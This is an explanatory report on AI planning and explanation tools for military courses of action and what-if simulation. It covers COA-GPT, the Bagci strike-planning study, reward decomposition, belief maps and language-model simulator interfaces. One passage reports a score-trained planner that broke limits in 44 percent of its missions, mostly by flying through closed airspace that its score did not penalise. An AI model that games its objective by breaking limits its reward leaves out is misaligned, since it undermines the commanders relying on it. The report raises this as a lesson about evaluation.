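In Deep Green, officers were to supply most of the options, partly because DARPA had found that leaders in the field generally did not want machine-made plans. Many current tools instead start from a machine-made plan, and they differ considerably in what they then simulate.

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) had a language model write plans for a force that must cross a river by several bridges and seize an objective. They ran each of five plans ten times in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. The score rose by 10 points for each unit across a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and fell by 10 for each friendly unit lost or retreating over a bridge. The best version of the system averaged a score 3.4 percent below a human expert's.

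The 50 rollouts are less informative than a commander might expect from that many. The game is mostly deterministic, so ten runs of one plan resemble each other, and most of the variation came from differences between the five plans. The policy was also very simple. Each unit received one order at the start and followed it to the end. COA-GPT's plans led to more friendly casualties than the other methods did, and Goecks and Waytowich suspect that this is because the human expert and the other AI systems could give new orders throughout. A sensible officer would adapt the plan during the operation, so these simulations may make some plans look worse than they are.

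The system was still in development in July 2026, when the Army used it in a large exercise at Fort Irwin. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) calls it an experimental platform for generating and comparing options. Leaders can now direct it by drawing on a shared map, much as Surdu had wanted.

Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Thunderforge, a project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the company Scale AI, would run AI wargames of alternative courses of action. BeSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* describes the project as still in its early stages, with some functions tried in a tabletop exercise and a link to DARPA's simulation software planned. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, has built SMACS, a framework that simulates combat strategies with random disruptions,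 including broken supply chains and cyberattacks.

Bagci and colleagues provide the most careful public test. Their simulator is Command: Modern Operations, a commercial wargame that models individual aircraft, sensors and missiles. There are 8,640 possible plans, each made up of six choices, including the route of the strike aircraft, the timing of the attack on the air defences and the largest share of those defences that may still be working if the aircraft are to continue. Simulating a typical mission takes three to four seconds. A mission breaks a limit if it loses too many crewed aircraft, brings one home with too little fuel or enters closed airspace. Bagci and colleagues wanted at most 5 percent of missions to break a limit.

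The planner trained on the score alone earned the most points but broke a limit in 44 percent of its test missions, mostly by flying through closed airspace, which the score did not penalise. A commander who saw only the score would have had no warning of this, so a useful simulation has to report consequences that the score leaves out.

Averages across scenarios can also mislead. One planner broke limits in 3.4 percent of its missions over all five scenarios, well within 5 percent, but all of those violations came from a single scenario, where the rate was 17 percent. A commander about to fly that mission needs to know the rate for that scenario.

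Bagci and colleagues tested each planner's top recommendation and also plans drawn at random from its policy, which is where a what-if tool might get the alternatives it offers. One method's top recommendations broke a limit in only 12 of 3,000 missions, but its randomly drawn plans did so in 174. An officer who trusted that planner's first choice would have been wrong to trust its alternatives as much. Bagci and colleagues' proposed method had 16 violations with its top recommendations and 19 with randomly drawn plans. It avoided the problem because it excludes any plan that a separately trained risk model rates as too dangerous.

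The same study shows that a tool can mislead by recommending inaction. In two scenarios, the planners trained to respect the limits usually advised standing down because they had not found a safe and effective plan within 8,000 training missions, although one existed. The right response for a commander depends on whether no safe plan exists or none has been found yet, and in the second case only further simulation can find one.

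Some simulators are too crude to support any of these questions. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, 2026) describes a small test suite for planning software and reports that an earlier version stored a description of each scenario that had no effect on the plans. Anyone who asked "what if the situation were different?" would have received the same plan again and might have taken it for a robust one. Vidra fixed the fault. It is easy to check any tool for the same problem by changing something that should matter and seeing whether the answer changes.

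### Where the simulation goes wrong

Each step of a rollout starts from the situation that the previous step predicted, so mistakes carry forward. If a forward model is right 98 percent of the time at each step, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole 20-step rollout right only about two-thirds of the time. A small error can also grow at a threshold. Suppose engineers close the bridge at noon, and the model predicts that the convoy will arrive at 11:50, but the real trucks would arrive ten minutes later. The simulated convoy crosses and the real one can't, so the ten-minute error grows to six hours.

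Errors that favour one plan are more important to look for than errors that affect both equally, which do less harm. If every trip takes 10 percent longer than the model predicts, then in the rain the valley loses 3.8 points and the hill road loses 3, and the recommendation stays the same. If only the hill road takes 10 percent longer, it drops to 62 and loses its lead.

What-if questions tend to produce these errors. Where no simulator exists, van der Waa and colleagues suggest training a forward model alongside the agent. Such a model is trained mostly on situations that the agent visits. The user's alternative leads to situations for which the model has less training data, so its predictions are likely to be worst for the plan that the user asked about. Van der Waa and colleagues do not discuss how such errors would affect their explanations. A convoy system that learned from a thousand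 valley trips and twenty hill trips should show a wider margin of error for the hills.

Speeding up a simulation can introduce more error. DARPA's *Improving Battle Planning Through AI* asks companies for reduced-order models, which are simplified versions of a full simulation that would judge courses of action much faster. DARPA (2025) told bidders that it will measure the models' accuracy against the data or simulator used to build them. That is a reasonable engineering test, but a model could pass it perfectly and still reproduce every mistake in the original simulator.

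Detecting rare events takes many more rollouts than estimating averages. Suppose the hill road carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would lose 500 points. That lowers the road's average by 5 points, enough to make the valley the better choice even in the rain. In more than a third of batches of 100 rollouts, the disaster would never occur and the hill road would still look best. Bagci and colleagues point out that showing with 95 percent confidence that a plan fails at most 5 percent of the time takes 59 trials without a failure. The same test takes 299 trials for a limit of 1 percent and about 3,000 for 0.1 percent. Blitzkrieg's search for different kinds of ending was one way to find such events without waiting for them to occur by chance, though no search will find an event that the forward model leaves out.

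Simulating another course of action is hardest when an opponent responds to the changed plan, because regularly acting on the what-if answer can make it wrong. Suppose raiders cause the losses on the hill road, and the estimate of 0.25 comes from a period when convoys mostly used the valley. If convoys start using the hills whenever it rains, the raiders may notice and wait there. Once the chance of losing a vehicle passes 0.4, the hill road scores less than 62 and the valley is the better choice again.

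Current simulators mostly avoid this problem by holding the enemy's plan fixed. In the COA-GPT tests, the enemy moves to set positions at the crossings and one air unit flies a fixed patrol. Goecks and Waytowich call this behaviour simplistic and hope to replace it. Bagci and colleagues vary the position of the air defences at random, but not in response to the strike plan. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, note that a plan built on a wrong prediction of the enemy's intentions may fail and put forces at greater risk. Vidra's test suite scores each plan against an opposing one, but the scores are invented and it uses no real data.

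Simulated forces may also have too much information. A simulated convoy that can see where the raiders are will do better than a real one. Losey reported that Eliahu Niewood, the Air Force official who plans to use AI for both sides of its wargames, said the service does not really know how to represent the fog of war, even for its own side.

Wargamers can now easily vary the enemy's behaviour. Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), an article by a wargaming practitioner, describes running a scenario thousands of times with different starting conditions, enemy actions and dice rolls. This improves on a single fixed enemy, but an enemy that varies at random is still less dangerous than one that is trying to win. Suppose the raiders have two ways to deploy, one with a 0.1 chance of destroying a vehicle in the hills and the other with a 0.6 chance. If the simulation picks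 between them at random, the hill road averages 63 and still scores higher than the valley in the rain. Raiders who know the convoy's route will choose the second, and the hill road then scores 58. A commander should therefore ask for the score against the most damaging response as well as the average.

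## Tracing predicted outcomes back to the system's objectives

When rain raises the risk of a bridge closure to 0.6, the convoy system recommends the hill road by 65 points to 62. Enough rollouts will confirm the 3-point lead, but they won't show where it comes from. The lead might come entirely from time saved, or the time saved might be outweighing a greater expected loss of vehicles. A commander who gives the trucks more weight than the software does would want to know which.

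### Dividing a score among objectives

Reward decomposition splits the predicted value of an action into the part due to each objective. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, use it to explain agents trained by reinforcement learning. Such an agent normally receives one number as its reward at each step and learns one Q-value for each action. Their agents receive a separate reward for each objective and learn a separate Q-value for each, and the total is the sum of the parts:

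Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over every objective *c*

Q_c is the future reward that the agent predicts from objective *c* alone. The agent still takes the action with the highest total. To explain why it prefers one action to another, the software subtracts the parts one by one. For the convoy in the rain, the result is:

| Objective | Hill road | Valley road | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 100 | 100 | 0 |
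| Time | −30 | −38 | +8 |
| Vehicles | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Total | 65 | 62 | +3 |

The hill road scores 8 points higher than the valley on time, because it takes 6 hours and the valley averages 7.6, but 5 points lower on vehicles. The software is therefore trading vehicles for time, and the commander can object to that specific trade.

Three objectives are easy to read, but a reward function for the video game Dota 2 had more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues propose a minimal sufficient explanation, a shortened list of reasons that is still enough to prove that one action scored higher. Suppose a fuller convoy score gave the hill road advantages of 8 points on time, 4 on fuel and 1 on drivers' rest, and disadvantages of 6 on vehicles, 3 on road damage and 1 on noise. The software adds up advantages, starting with the largest, until they exceed the 10 points of disadvantages. Time and fuel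 are enough, at 12 points, so rest is left out. The software then looks for the fewest disadvantages that make both of those advantages necessary. Vehicles and road damage total 9 points, which outweighs the 8 for time alone, so noise is left out and the commander sees four reasons instead of six.

The shorter list makes it harder to check the software's priorities, because it can omit an objective that the builders gave too little weight. If noise could reveal the convoy to raiders, the commander would want to see that noise counted for only one point.

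The parts also have to describe what the agent will really do, and some training methods produce parts that don't. One earlier method, hybrid reward architecture, trains each part as if every later action would serve that part's objective alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it in a small grid containing treasure, gold, cliffs and a monster. The agent reached the cell directly below the treasure and then walked into a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, and the part for gold predicted that the agent could still collect some gold if it waited, but the agent never went to get any.

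SARSA, a standard learning method, has a different problem. It learns the value of the agent's behaviour during training, when the agent sometimes acts at random to explore, so the parts include the effects of mistakes that the finished agent won't make. Juozapaitis and colleagues' own method first finds the next action with the highest total, then updates every part on the assumption that the agent will take that action. They prove that the parts converge to the correct values if the agent stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action in every situation. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks. A network came close to the exact values in the grid, but it was simple enough to be equivalent to a table.

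*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* later extended the method to actor-critic algorithms, which train one component to choose actions and another to estimate their value. It uses the separate value estimates for each objective to help designers find out why training fails. Every version of the method requires someone to list the objectives before training, so it can't be applied directly to a system whose objectives nobody listed.

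### Changing the weights

Once the commander can see the parts, they may ask what the system would do if the parts were weighted differently. If each lost vehicle subtracted *v* points, the hill road would score 70 − 0.25*v* and the valley road would still score 62. The scores are equal at *v* = 32, so the system would return to the valley road if the penalty rose from 20 points to more than 32.

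Few commanders have an opinion about whether a truck is worth 32 points. But each hour subtracts 5 points, so the same threshold can be expressed as a choice between losing a truck and arriving 6.4 hours late. A commander who would accept a delay of more than 6.4 hours to save a truck should take the valley.

This calculation assumes that the two roads are the only plans. Suppose the convoy could also drive slowly through the hills, taking 7 hours with a 0.05 chance of losing a vehicle. At 20 points per vehicle, slow driving scores 64, so there is no reason for the system's explanation to mention it. Between 25 and 60 points per vehicle, it scores higher than both fast driving and the valley road. In that range, the correct answer to "what if vehicles mattered more?" would be to slow down, but a tool that only reweighted the two original scores would miss it.

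To show what it would do under new weights, the system has to choose again using those weights. Software that calculates scores on request can do this quickly. A trained agent may need more training, because each part it learned describes the results of a policy suited to the old weights.

### What people learn from the parts

Amitai and colleagues found that charts of this kind worked best alongside videos of the alternative future. An earlier study by Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), tested the charts on 124 people who had never taken an AI course. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four quadrants of a map. Its score combined six kinds of reward, including damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones.

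Participants predicted which quadrant the agent would attack, then saw what it did. A control group saw nothing more. The other groups also saw reward bars, saliency maps, or both. The reward bars charted the six parts of the predicted value for each possible attack, and the saliency maps highlighted the objects that most affected those predictions. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

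| Comparison of description scores | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 8.37 | 0.005 |
| Everyone who saw reward bars against everyone who did not | 6.45 | 0.012 |
| Everyone who saw saliency maps against everyone who did not | 3.00 | 0.086 |

F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and p is the chance of a gap at least this large if the explanations had no effect. People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps understood the agent significantly better than the control group, but people who saw only reward bars did not. The result in the middle row is stronger partly because it includes the people who also had saliency maps.

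Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. No group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions. On three of those decisions, the people with both explanations were the least accurate and the control group was the most accurate. Some participants with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen, while people in the control group relied on simple rules such as "it attacks the weakest enemy". The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. When the agent chose an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones, no group did better than random guessing.

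These predictions were a hard test because participants saw each explanation only after making their prediction, so they had to apply what they had learned from earlier decisions to a new one. A commander has an easier task when reading a chart about the current decision, but not when anticipating the system's next move.

The reward bars did reveal a fault in the agent's values, which included heavy penalties for damaging friendly forts even when the agent attacked enemies. The trained agent never seemed to attack a friend when it had another option. Anderson and colleagues traced the fault to SARSA, because the agent had sometimes attacked friends at random during training and its values still included the penalties for those attacks. Eight participants noticed the problem, and all of them had seen the reward bars. This is encouraging for the method, but about half of the 124 participants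 saw the bars, and most of those did not mention the problem.

### Adding a demand and planning again

A commander may want to impose a requirement instead of adjusting a weight. A planner can treat the hospital's eight-hour deadline as a constraint that every acceptable plan must satisfy, rather than add a bonus to the score for meeting it. If the commander insists on certainty of meeting the deadline, that rules out the valley road. In dry weather, this leaves the hill road, which scores 65 points instead of 77. The commander can then decide whether certainty is worth losing 12 points, without having to invent a bonus.

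Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, built a general tool on this idea. They began by showing three automatically generated plans to 15 people and collecting their questions. Of the 168 questions, 157 began with "why", and the commonest kind asked why an action was in the plan at all. The tool handles seven kinds of contrastive question in the same way:

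1. The user chooses a form of question and fills in the details.
2. The software turns the user's alternative into a constraint and adds it to the planning model.
3. The original planner solves the constrained problem.
4. A separate program checks that the new plan is also valid under the original model.
5. The user sees the two plans side by side, with their differences and costs, and can ask another question about either.

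In the paper's running example, two warehouse robots named Tom and Jerry have to store two pallets. The best plan takes 20.003 minutes (the planner leaves gaps of a thousandth of a minute between some actions) and has Jerry carry both pallets. Tom passes the second pallet early on, so a user might ask why Tom doesn't load it. To answer, the software creates a marker that becomes true only when Tom has loaded that pallet, adds it to the goal, and plans again. The new plan takes 23.502 minutes, so the user learns that using Tom would take about 3.5 minutes longer.

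A planner can also include the action a user asks about without making it useful. When a user asked why Tom did not prepare a certain shelf, the new plan had Tom prepare it and then continued as before, without using the shelf. Krarup and colleagues then required the action to contribute to one of the goals. In the next plan, which took 29.003 minutes, Tom set a pallet down on the prepared shelf and then picked it up again. This made the shelf part of the delivery, but hardly in the way the user would have had in mind. A convoy planner told to "use the scouts" could similarly send them out without using their report, so a commander should look at what the added action achieves as well as its drawbacks.

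Krarup and colleagues also measured how long people would have to wait. They generated 840 constrained problems from standard planning tests, such as scheduling lifts and stacking crates. The median increase in planning time was under 4 seconds for every test problem. For 86 of the 840, the planner found no plan within the time limit, which was three minutes for all but one of the test problems. Running out of time does not prove that no plan exists, so a tool should not report it as "impossible".

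Some constrained plans were better than the originals. A constraint only removes options, so the planner must have missed a better plan the first time. In one crate-stacking problem, forcing a randomly chosen change shortened the plan by about a third. This is a good reason to question a planner even when its recommendation looks sensible. It also makes it harder to measure how much a demand worsens a plan, because the difference between the two plans depends partly on how lucky the planner was in finding each one.

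In a study of the finished tool, ten people used the full version and ten used one without the highlighted differences and costs. When given statements that the explanations were satisfying, people typically answered "somewhat agree" in the first group and neutral in the second. People with the full version also asked more questions, an average of 5.1 compared with 3.7. The study measured opinions but not whether anybody understood the plan better, and Amitai and colleagues' results suggest that satisfaction and understanding are separate.

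### Finding out which goals conflict

Comparing a plan with one alternative can mislead even if the planner finds the best plan every time. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020) point out in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* that the two plans may differ in ways that have nothing to do with the user's question. If the plan in which Tom loads the pallet also sends Jerry by another route, the user can't tell whether the change of route was necessary. They instead look for what all plans that meet the user's demand have in common.

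In one example, a truck has 13 units of fuel and three packages to deliver to different places. A second truck has no fuel. The first truck can deliver any two packages but not all three. If a user asks why the plan leaves out the first package, the answer is that delivering it would mean giving up at least one of the others. This is true of every possible plan, so the user knows that a cleverer route wouldn't avoid the problem. With 16 units of fuel, the conflict disappears.

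The three deliveries form what Eifler and colleagues call a minimal unsolvable goal subset. No plan can achieve all the goals in such a set, but removing any one of them makes the rest achievable. To find these sets, the software can start with all the goals and use a planner to check whether any plan achieves them. Whenever no plan does, it removes one goal at a time and tests each smaller set. The number of combinations grows as quickly as when a replay tests groups of facts, so a complete search can become very slow. Answering one question is easier because the software keeps the goals named in the question fixed and varies only the others.

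Each "no" has to rest on a proof that no plan exists. If the software counted time-outs as "no", it might make a commander choose between two compatible goals. Even a proof applies only to the model, and it would not hold in practice if the depot had a fuel can that nobody had entered in the model.

This kind of answer suits a commander who has several demands and doesn't want to rank them all in advance. It shows which demands conflict and leaves the choice to the person with the authority to make it. Reward decomposition instead shows how the software has already made the trade-off.

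Eifler et al. (2020), in *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, later extended the method to demands about the order of events, such as visiting one village before another, and made the search much faster. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) describes explanations that include only conflicts involving a demand the user has just added, so the effect of the latest decision is easier to see. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), language-model agents present the conflicts in conversation, along with "resolutions", sets of demands the user could drop to make a plan possible again.

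### The future behind a score

At a bridge risk of 0.5, both roads score 65. The valley road has an even chance of 80 or 50, while the hill road has a 75% chance of 70 and a 25% chance of 50. Someone who saw only the score could not tell the roads apart.

Reward decomposition would distinguish the two roads, because only the hill road loses points on vehicles, but not two expectations about the same road that lose the same points. In the rain, the valley road loses 38 points on time whether the system expects a 60 percent chance of a 10-hour trip or a 30 percent chance of a 16-hour trip. A commander who knows the bridge could spot the mistake in either expectation, but only if the explanation states that expectation.

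Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that if a problem has several optimal policies, no method applied after training can guarantee a correct account of which future an agent's learned values were based on. In their counterexample, an agent moves either up or down, then earns 2 points if it chooses its next move well and 1 if it doesn't. Both first moves are worth 2 points, so a starting value of 2 is consistent with either path.

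The convoy meets the theorem's condition about several optimal policies at a bridge risk of exactly 0.5, where the two roads tie, but not at 0.6. The two expectations about the valley show that a score can be ambiguous without a tie, though the theorem does not cover that case. The theorem also concerns only what can be inferred from the values. An engineer who has the trained agent and a forward model can still simulate what the agent would do, but the simulated future may differ from the one that shaped the agent's values during training.

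To recover that future, Yau and colleagues record it as the agent learns. For each situation and action, their software keeps a belief map, which holds the number of times the agent's estimate counts on reaching every other situation and taking each action there. A common training method, Q-learning, adjusts a Q-value after each step like this:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the next situation and *a\** is the action with the highest Q-value there. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The belief map H changes at the same moment and by the same rule:

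H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

The only new term is 1(s, a), a map with a 1 for the situation and action that have just occurred and 0 everywhere else. It replaces the reward, so the resulting map counts events, whereas the Q-value adds up rewards.

Suppose the convoy system has learned to expect the bridge to be open on half of its valley trips. A trip scores 80 if the bridge is open and 50 if it is closed, so the system's estimate for the valley is 65. α is 0.1 and γ is 1. On the next trip the bridge is closed, and the estimate falls by a tenth of the 15-point difference, to 63.5. In the belief map, the entry for a closed bridge rises from 0.5 to 0.55, and the entry for an open bridge falls to 0.45. Multiplying each entry by its score and adding the results gives 0.45 × 80 + 0.55 × 50 = 63.5, which matches the new estimate.

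Yau and colleagues call this match consistency. In general form, with R(s′, a′) as the reward for taking action *a′* in situation *s′*, the equation is:

Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[s′, a′] × R(s′, a′), summed over every situation *s′* and action *a′*

The belief map is provably an exact account of what went into the score after every update if the agent stores its values in a table, that table and the belief map both start at zero, and each action in each situation always earns the same reward.

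In a blackjack experiment, they trained one agent well and another on a small, fixed set of past games, then compared each agent's belief map with a forward simulation, starting from a hand worth 7 against a dealer showing 5. The poorly trained agent's belief map differed from its simulated future. Its values gave too much weight to going bust (exceeding 21 and losing) after taking another card, so it tended to stop drawing too early. A simulation alone would have shown what was likely to happen, but not that the agent had learned to expect something else.

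The convoy system could fail the same way. Suppose the real probability that the bridge is closed is 0.1, but the system learned from a few valley trips in an unusually wet month, when the bridge was closed 60 percent of the time. It scores the hills 65 and the valley 62, so it recommends the hills. A commander who runs an accurate simulation gets 77 for the valley and 65 for the hills, and can't understand the recommendation. The belief map would show the system's estimate of 0.6, and the commander could overrule the system because that estimate is too high.

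An agent's belief map can differ from simulation without the agent being wrong. Yau and colleagues also trained an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart. The simulator produced the same motion every time, but the agent received only rough readings of the pole's position and speed. Its belief map was more spread out than the simulation, as it should have been given what the agent could observe.

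Belief maps can also be compared between actions. In a game where a taxi must collect a passenger, subtracting the second-best action's map from the best action's map revealed two different routes of equal value. These routes are a real example of the tie in the theorem, and the Q-values could not have shown them.

The guarantee of consistency does not hold for deep networks, because they start from random numbers instead of zeros and only approximate the values they are trained to predict. Yau and colleagues still obtained informative maps from networks, but warn that an inaccurate map could attribute the wrong intention to an agent and lead people to blame it wrongly after an accident. One can check a map by multiplying it by the rewards and comparing the result with the Q-value. A large gap shows that the map is unreliable, but a small one doesn't prove it right, since different maps can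 produce the same total.

Belief maps also become very large. The taxi game has 500 situations and six actions, which makes 3,000 situation-action pairs. A full set of belief maps needs an entry for every combination of two pairs, or 9 million entries. A military simulation has far more situations. Yau and colleagues suggest recording a short list of concepts that people recognise instead of every situation. For the convoy, these might be "bridge closed" and "vehicle lost". Engineers also have to plan for belief maps before training, so a commander can't get one for a finished system.

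### When each outcome is expected

A belief map shows which outcomes an estimate depends on but not when they would happen, and reward decomposition has the same gap. For the convoy in the rain, the valley route has a 0.4 chance of arriving at hour 4 and a 0.6 chance of arriving at hour 10, while the hill road arrives at hour 6. A commander with an eight-hour deadline can see from those times that the valley route has a 0.6 chance of being late, but its average of 7.6 hours makes it look safe.

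*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) restores the timing by training an agent to predict each of its next *N* rewards separately, with one further number for everything after that. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, extend the idea to any outcome a user cares about, including the probability of a particular event. They write the value of an action as a sum over future steps *h*:

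Q(s, a) = Σ γ^h O_h(s, a)

O_h is the expected outcome *h* steps after the action. The software learns it by estimating the total over one step, two steps, three steps and so on, then subtracting each total from the next to get each step's contribution. If the reward is the sum of several objectives, the software can also split each step's contribution by objective. It doesn't need a forward model, because it learns the predictions directly from experience.

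Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a game in which a taxi had limited fuel and traffic delayed it on one move in ten. With 10 units of fuel, the predictions showed the taxi collecting its passenger at step 4 or 5 and finishing at about step 9 or 10, usually without refuelling. With 9 units, they showed it refuelling first and collecting the passenger at about step 18 or later. The predictions for 10 units also showed a possible penalty at step 10 for running out of fuel after several delays. A designer who thought that risk too high could increase the penalty and retrain the taxi.

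In another situation, they compared the taxi's preferred move, south, with a move east. Going south led to a quick pickup but gave the taxi about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. Going east made the taxi refuel first, but its risk of running out over the whole trip was similar, and it spent more on fuel and travel. The preference for south was therefore reasonable under the taxi's objectives. An operator who knew the risk of going south might still look for a third option, and the total score would not have shown that risk.

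The predictions were accurate on average, with a mean squared error below 0.0006 for every event when compared with exact calculations. The worst errors were much larger, particularly for actions that the taxi would not have chosen. For those actions, the largest error in the predicted probability of completing the trip at a given step averaged 0.44 across ten training runs, compared with 0.12 for the chosen actions. What-if questions are usually about actions the system didn't choose. Ruggeri and colleagues propose adding confidence intervals in future work, which would let an operator see when the prediction for an alternative is too uncertain to justify rejecting that alternative.

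## Using a language model to put questions to a simulator

A commander can ask "what if we had an escort?" in a few seconds, but specialists must enter exact settings for every force, route and rule of behaviour before a simulator can run. Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025) reports that a team often needs a month or more to set up a scenario in AFSIM, a simulation framework that the US military uses widely. Kelly Diaz of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) took a week of AFSIM training and still couldn't do anything with it. APL has built GenWar, in which a language model turns a plain-English request into AFSIM inputs within minutes.

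### From a question to a command and back

Suppose the chance of a closed bridge is 0.4, so the valley road scores 68 points and the hill road 65. The commander asks about an escort for the hill road. The convoy's forward model does not include escorts, but it has a setting for the chance of losing a vehicle, so the language model changes that setting.

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | "What if the convoy had an escort in the hills?" |
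| Command | `whatif(road=hill, loss_chance=0.05, runs=10000)` |
| Simulator's output | Hill 69.0, valley 68.0, standard error of the difference 0.15 |
| Answer | "With an escort, the hill road would be better by 1 point." |

The command is valid, and the answer reports the output accurately. But the language model made up the figure of 0.05. Without an escort, the chance of losing a vehicle is 0.25, and the software has no information on how much an escort would reduce it. The conclusion depends on the made-up figure, because the hill road is better than the valley only if the chance falls below 0.1. A more useful answer would be "The hill road would be better if an escort cut the chance of losing a vehicle to less than 0.1." The commander could then judge whether an escort would achieve that.

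APL's staff argue that GenWar limits the harm a language model can do because AFSIM rejects nonsensical inputs. Andrew Mara, an APL analyst, gave the example of landing 16 aircraft on the moon. A check like this would not catch a plausible input that the commander never intended, such as a probability of 0.05. Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar Sim* describes the system's decision modelling as traceable, but the trace would reveal this error only if it showed which settings came from the user and which from the language model.

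### Letting the language model choose the experiments

The escort question names the change to simulate. "Why did you take the valley road?" does not, so someone or something has to decide which changes to try. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, give that job to the language model. Their method, AXIS (Agentic eXplanations via Interrogative Simulation), explains the actions of simulated cars in traffic:

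1. The software describes the scene in text, including where each car went, how fast and with which manoeuvres, and adds the user's question.
2. The language model replies with one command for the simulator.
3. The simulator runs the command. Cars that the command does not control keep following their own policies, so they can react to the change.
4. The software turns the result into text. This includes the reward of the car in question, divided into parts such as the time taken to reach its goal.
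5. The language model writes a provisional explanation, which the software adds to the record.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the language model replies "DONE" or ten rounds have passed. It then writes a final explanation from the whole record.

The language model has four commands. `add` puts another car in the scene, `remove` reruns the scene without one of the cars, `whatif` makes a car carry out a chosen manoeuvre from a chosen time, and `what` looks up what a car was doing. These commands can change the situation or a car's actions but not its objective, so AXIS can't test what a car would do if that objective gave more weight to comfort.

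AXIS draws on a psychological theory of how people pick causes. If a drunk driver hits a tree, people tend to blame the drinking, because when they imagine similar situations, the crash happens if the driver is drunk but not if the driver is sober. AXIS similarly runs variations of a situation and looks for changes that prevent the action.

In one scene, a user asks why vehicle 0 changed lanes to the left. Vehicle 1 had cut in front of it and begun slowing down to turn right, while vehicle 2 was waiting at a junction. The published example contains four commands:

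| Command | Simulator's result | Language model's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| `what(1, 40)` | Vehicle 1 was changing lanes to the right | Vehicle 1 was merging into vehicle 0's lane |
| `remove(1)` | Vehicle 0 stays in its lane | Vehicle 0 changed lanes in response to vehicle 1 |
| `whatif(0, [follow-lane], 40)` | Both vehicles continue in the same lane | Staying in lane would have been less safe and less efficient |
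| `what(2, 60)` | Vehicle 2 was giving way | Vehicle 2 had no influence |

The final explanation is that vehicle 1's lane change blocked vehicle 0's path and slowed it down. The `remove(1)` run is good evidence for this, because vehicle 0 no longer changed lanes. The conclusion about vehicle 2 is probably right, but the command used only looked up what vehicle 2 was doing, which cannot show whether vehicle 0 would have acted differently without vehicle 2. Running `remove(2)` would have tested that.

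### Why AXIS names the manoeuvres

The simulator controls each car with two numbers, one for acceleration and one for steering, and updates them 20 times a second, so a five-second lane change takes 100 pairs of numbers. Language models are poor at reading such long lists, and they would have even more trouble writing one that made a car change lanes smoothly.

AXIS groups these numbers into named manoeuvres, such as "change left", "stop" and "exit". Each manoeuvre has a set of situations in which it can start, a policy that drives the car, and a set of situations in which it ends. When the language model names a manoeuvre, that manoeuvre's policy produces the steering and acceleration. To describe recorded driving, the software finds the manoeuvre whose start and end conditions match. Gyevnár and colleagues tested which parts of the scene description improved the explanations, and found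 that the named manoeuvres consistently helped both language models they tried.

The drawback is that the language model can only test manoeuvres on the list. If the convoy's list contained only "valley road" and "hill road", both at normal speed, the model could not test driving slowly through the hills, even if that plan scored highest.

### How well AXIS's explanations scored

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models in ten driving scenarios with up to five cars each. For comparison, the same models explained each scene without the simulator. Another language model, Claude 3.5, rated each explanation's correctness from 1 to 5 against an expert's description of the scene. It also read the explanation and predicted the car's goal and next manoeuvre, choosing each from four options.

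An earlier version, which Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) published under the same title, lists all 22 user questions, so it is possible to convert the published accuracies into numbers of correct predictions. Each cell shows the result without the simulator, then with AXIS:

| Language model | Correctness rating | Goals predicted, of 22 | Next manoeuvres predicted, of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
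| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 13 → 16 | 13 → 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 11 → 16 | 13 → 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 10 → 14 | 6 → 14 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 12 → 15 | 13 → 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 11 → 11 | 13 → 11 |

Gyevnár and colleagues report that perceived correctness rose by at least 7.7 percent for every model, although their table shows a gain of about 7 percent for DeepSeek-R1. They also report that goal prediction improved by at least 23 percent in relative terms for four models. For GPT-4.1, this means three more correct predictions out of 22. Predictions of the next manoeuvre got worse for three of the five models.

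The comparison also favours AXIS. AXIS produces an explanation in every round, and its published scores use the round that the judge itself rated highest, whereas the models without a simulator had one attempt. Ratings vary by chance, so the best of about five attempts would usually beat a single attempt even if the simulations did not improve the explanations.

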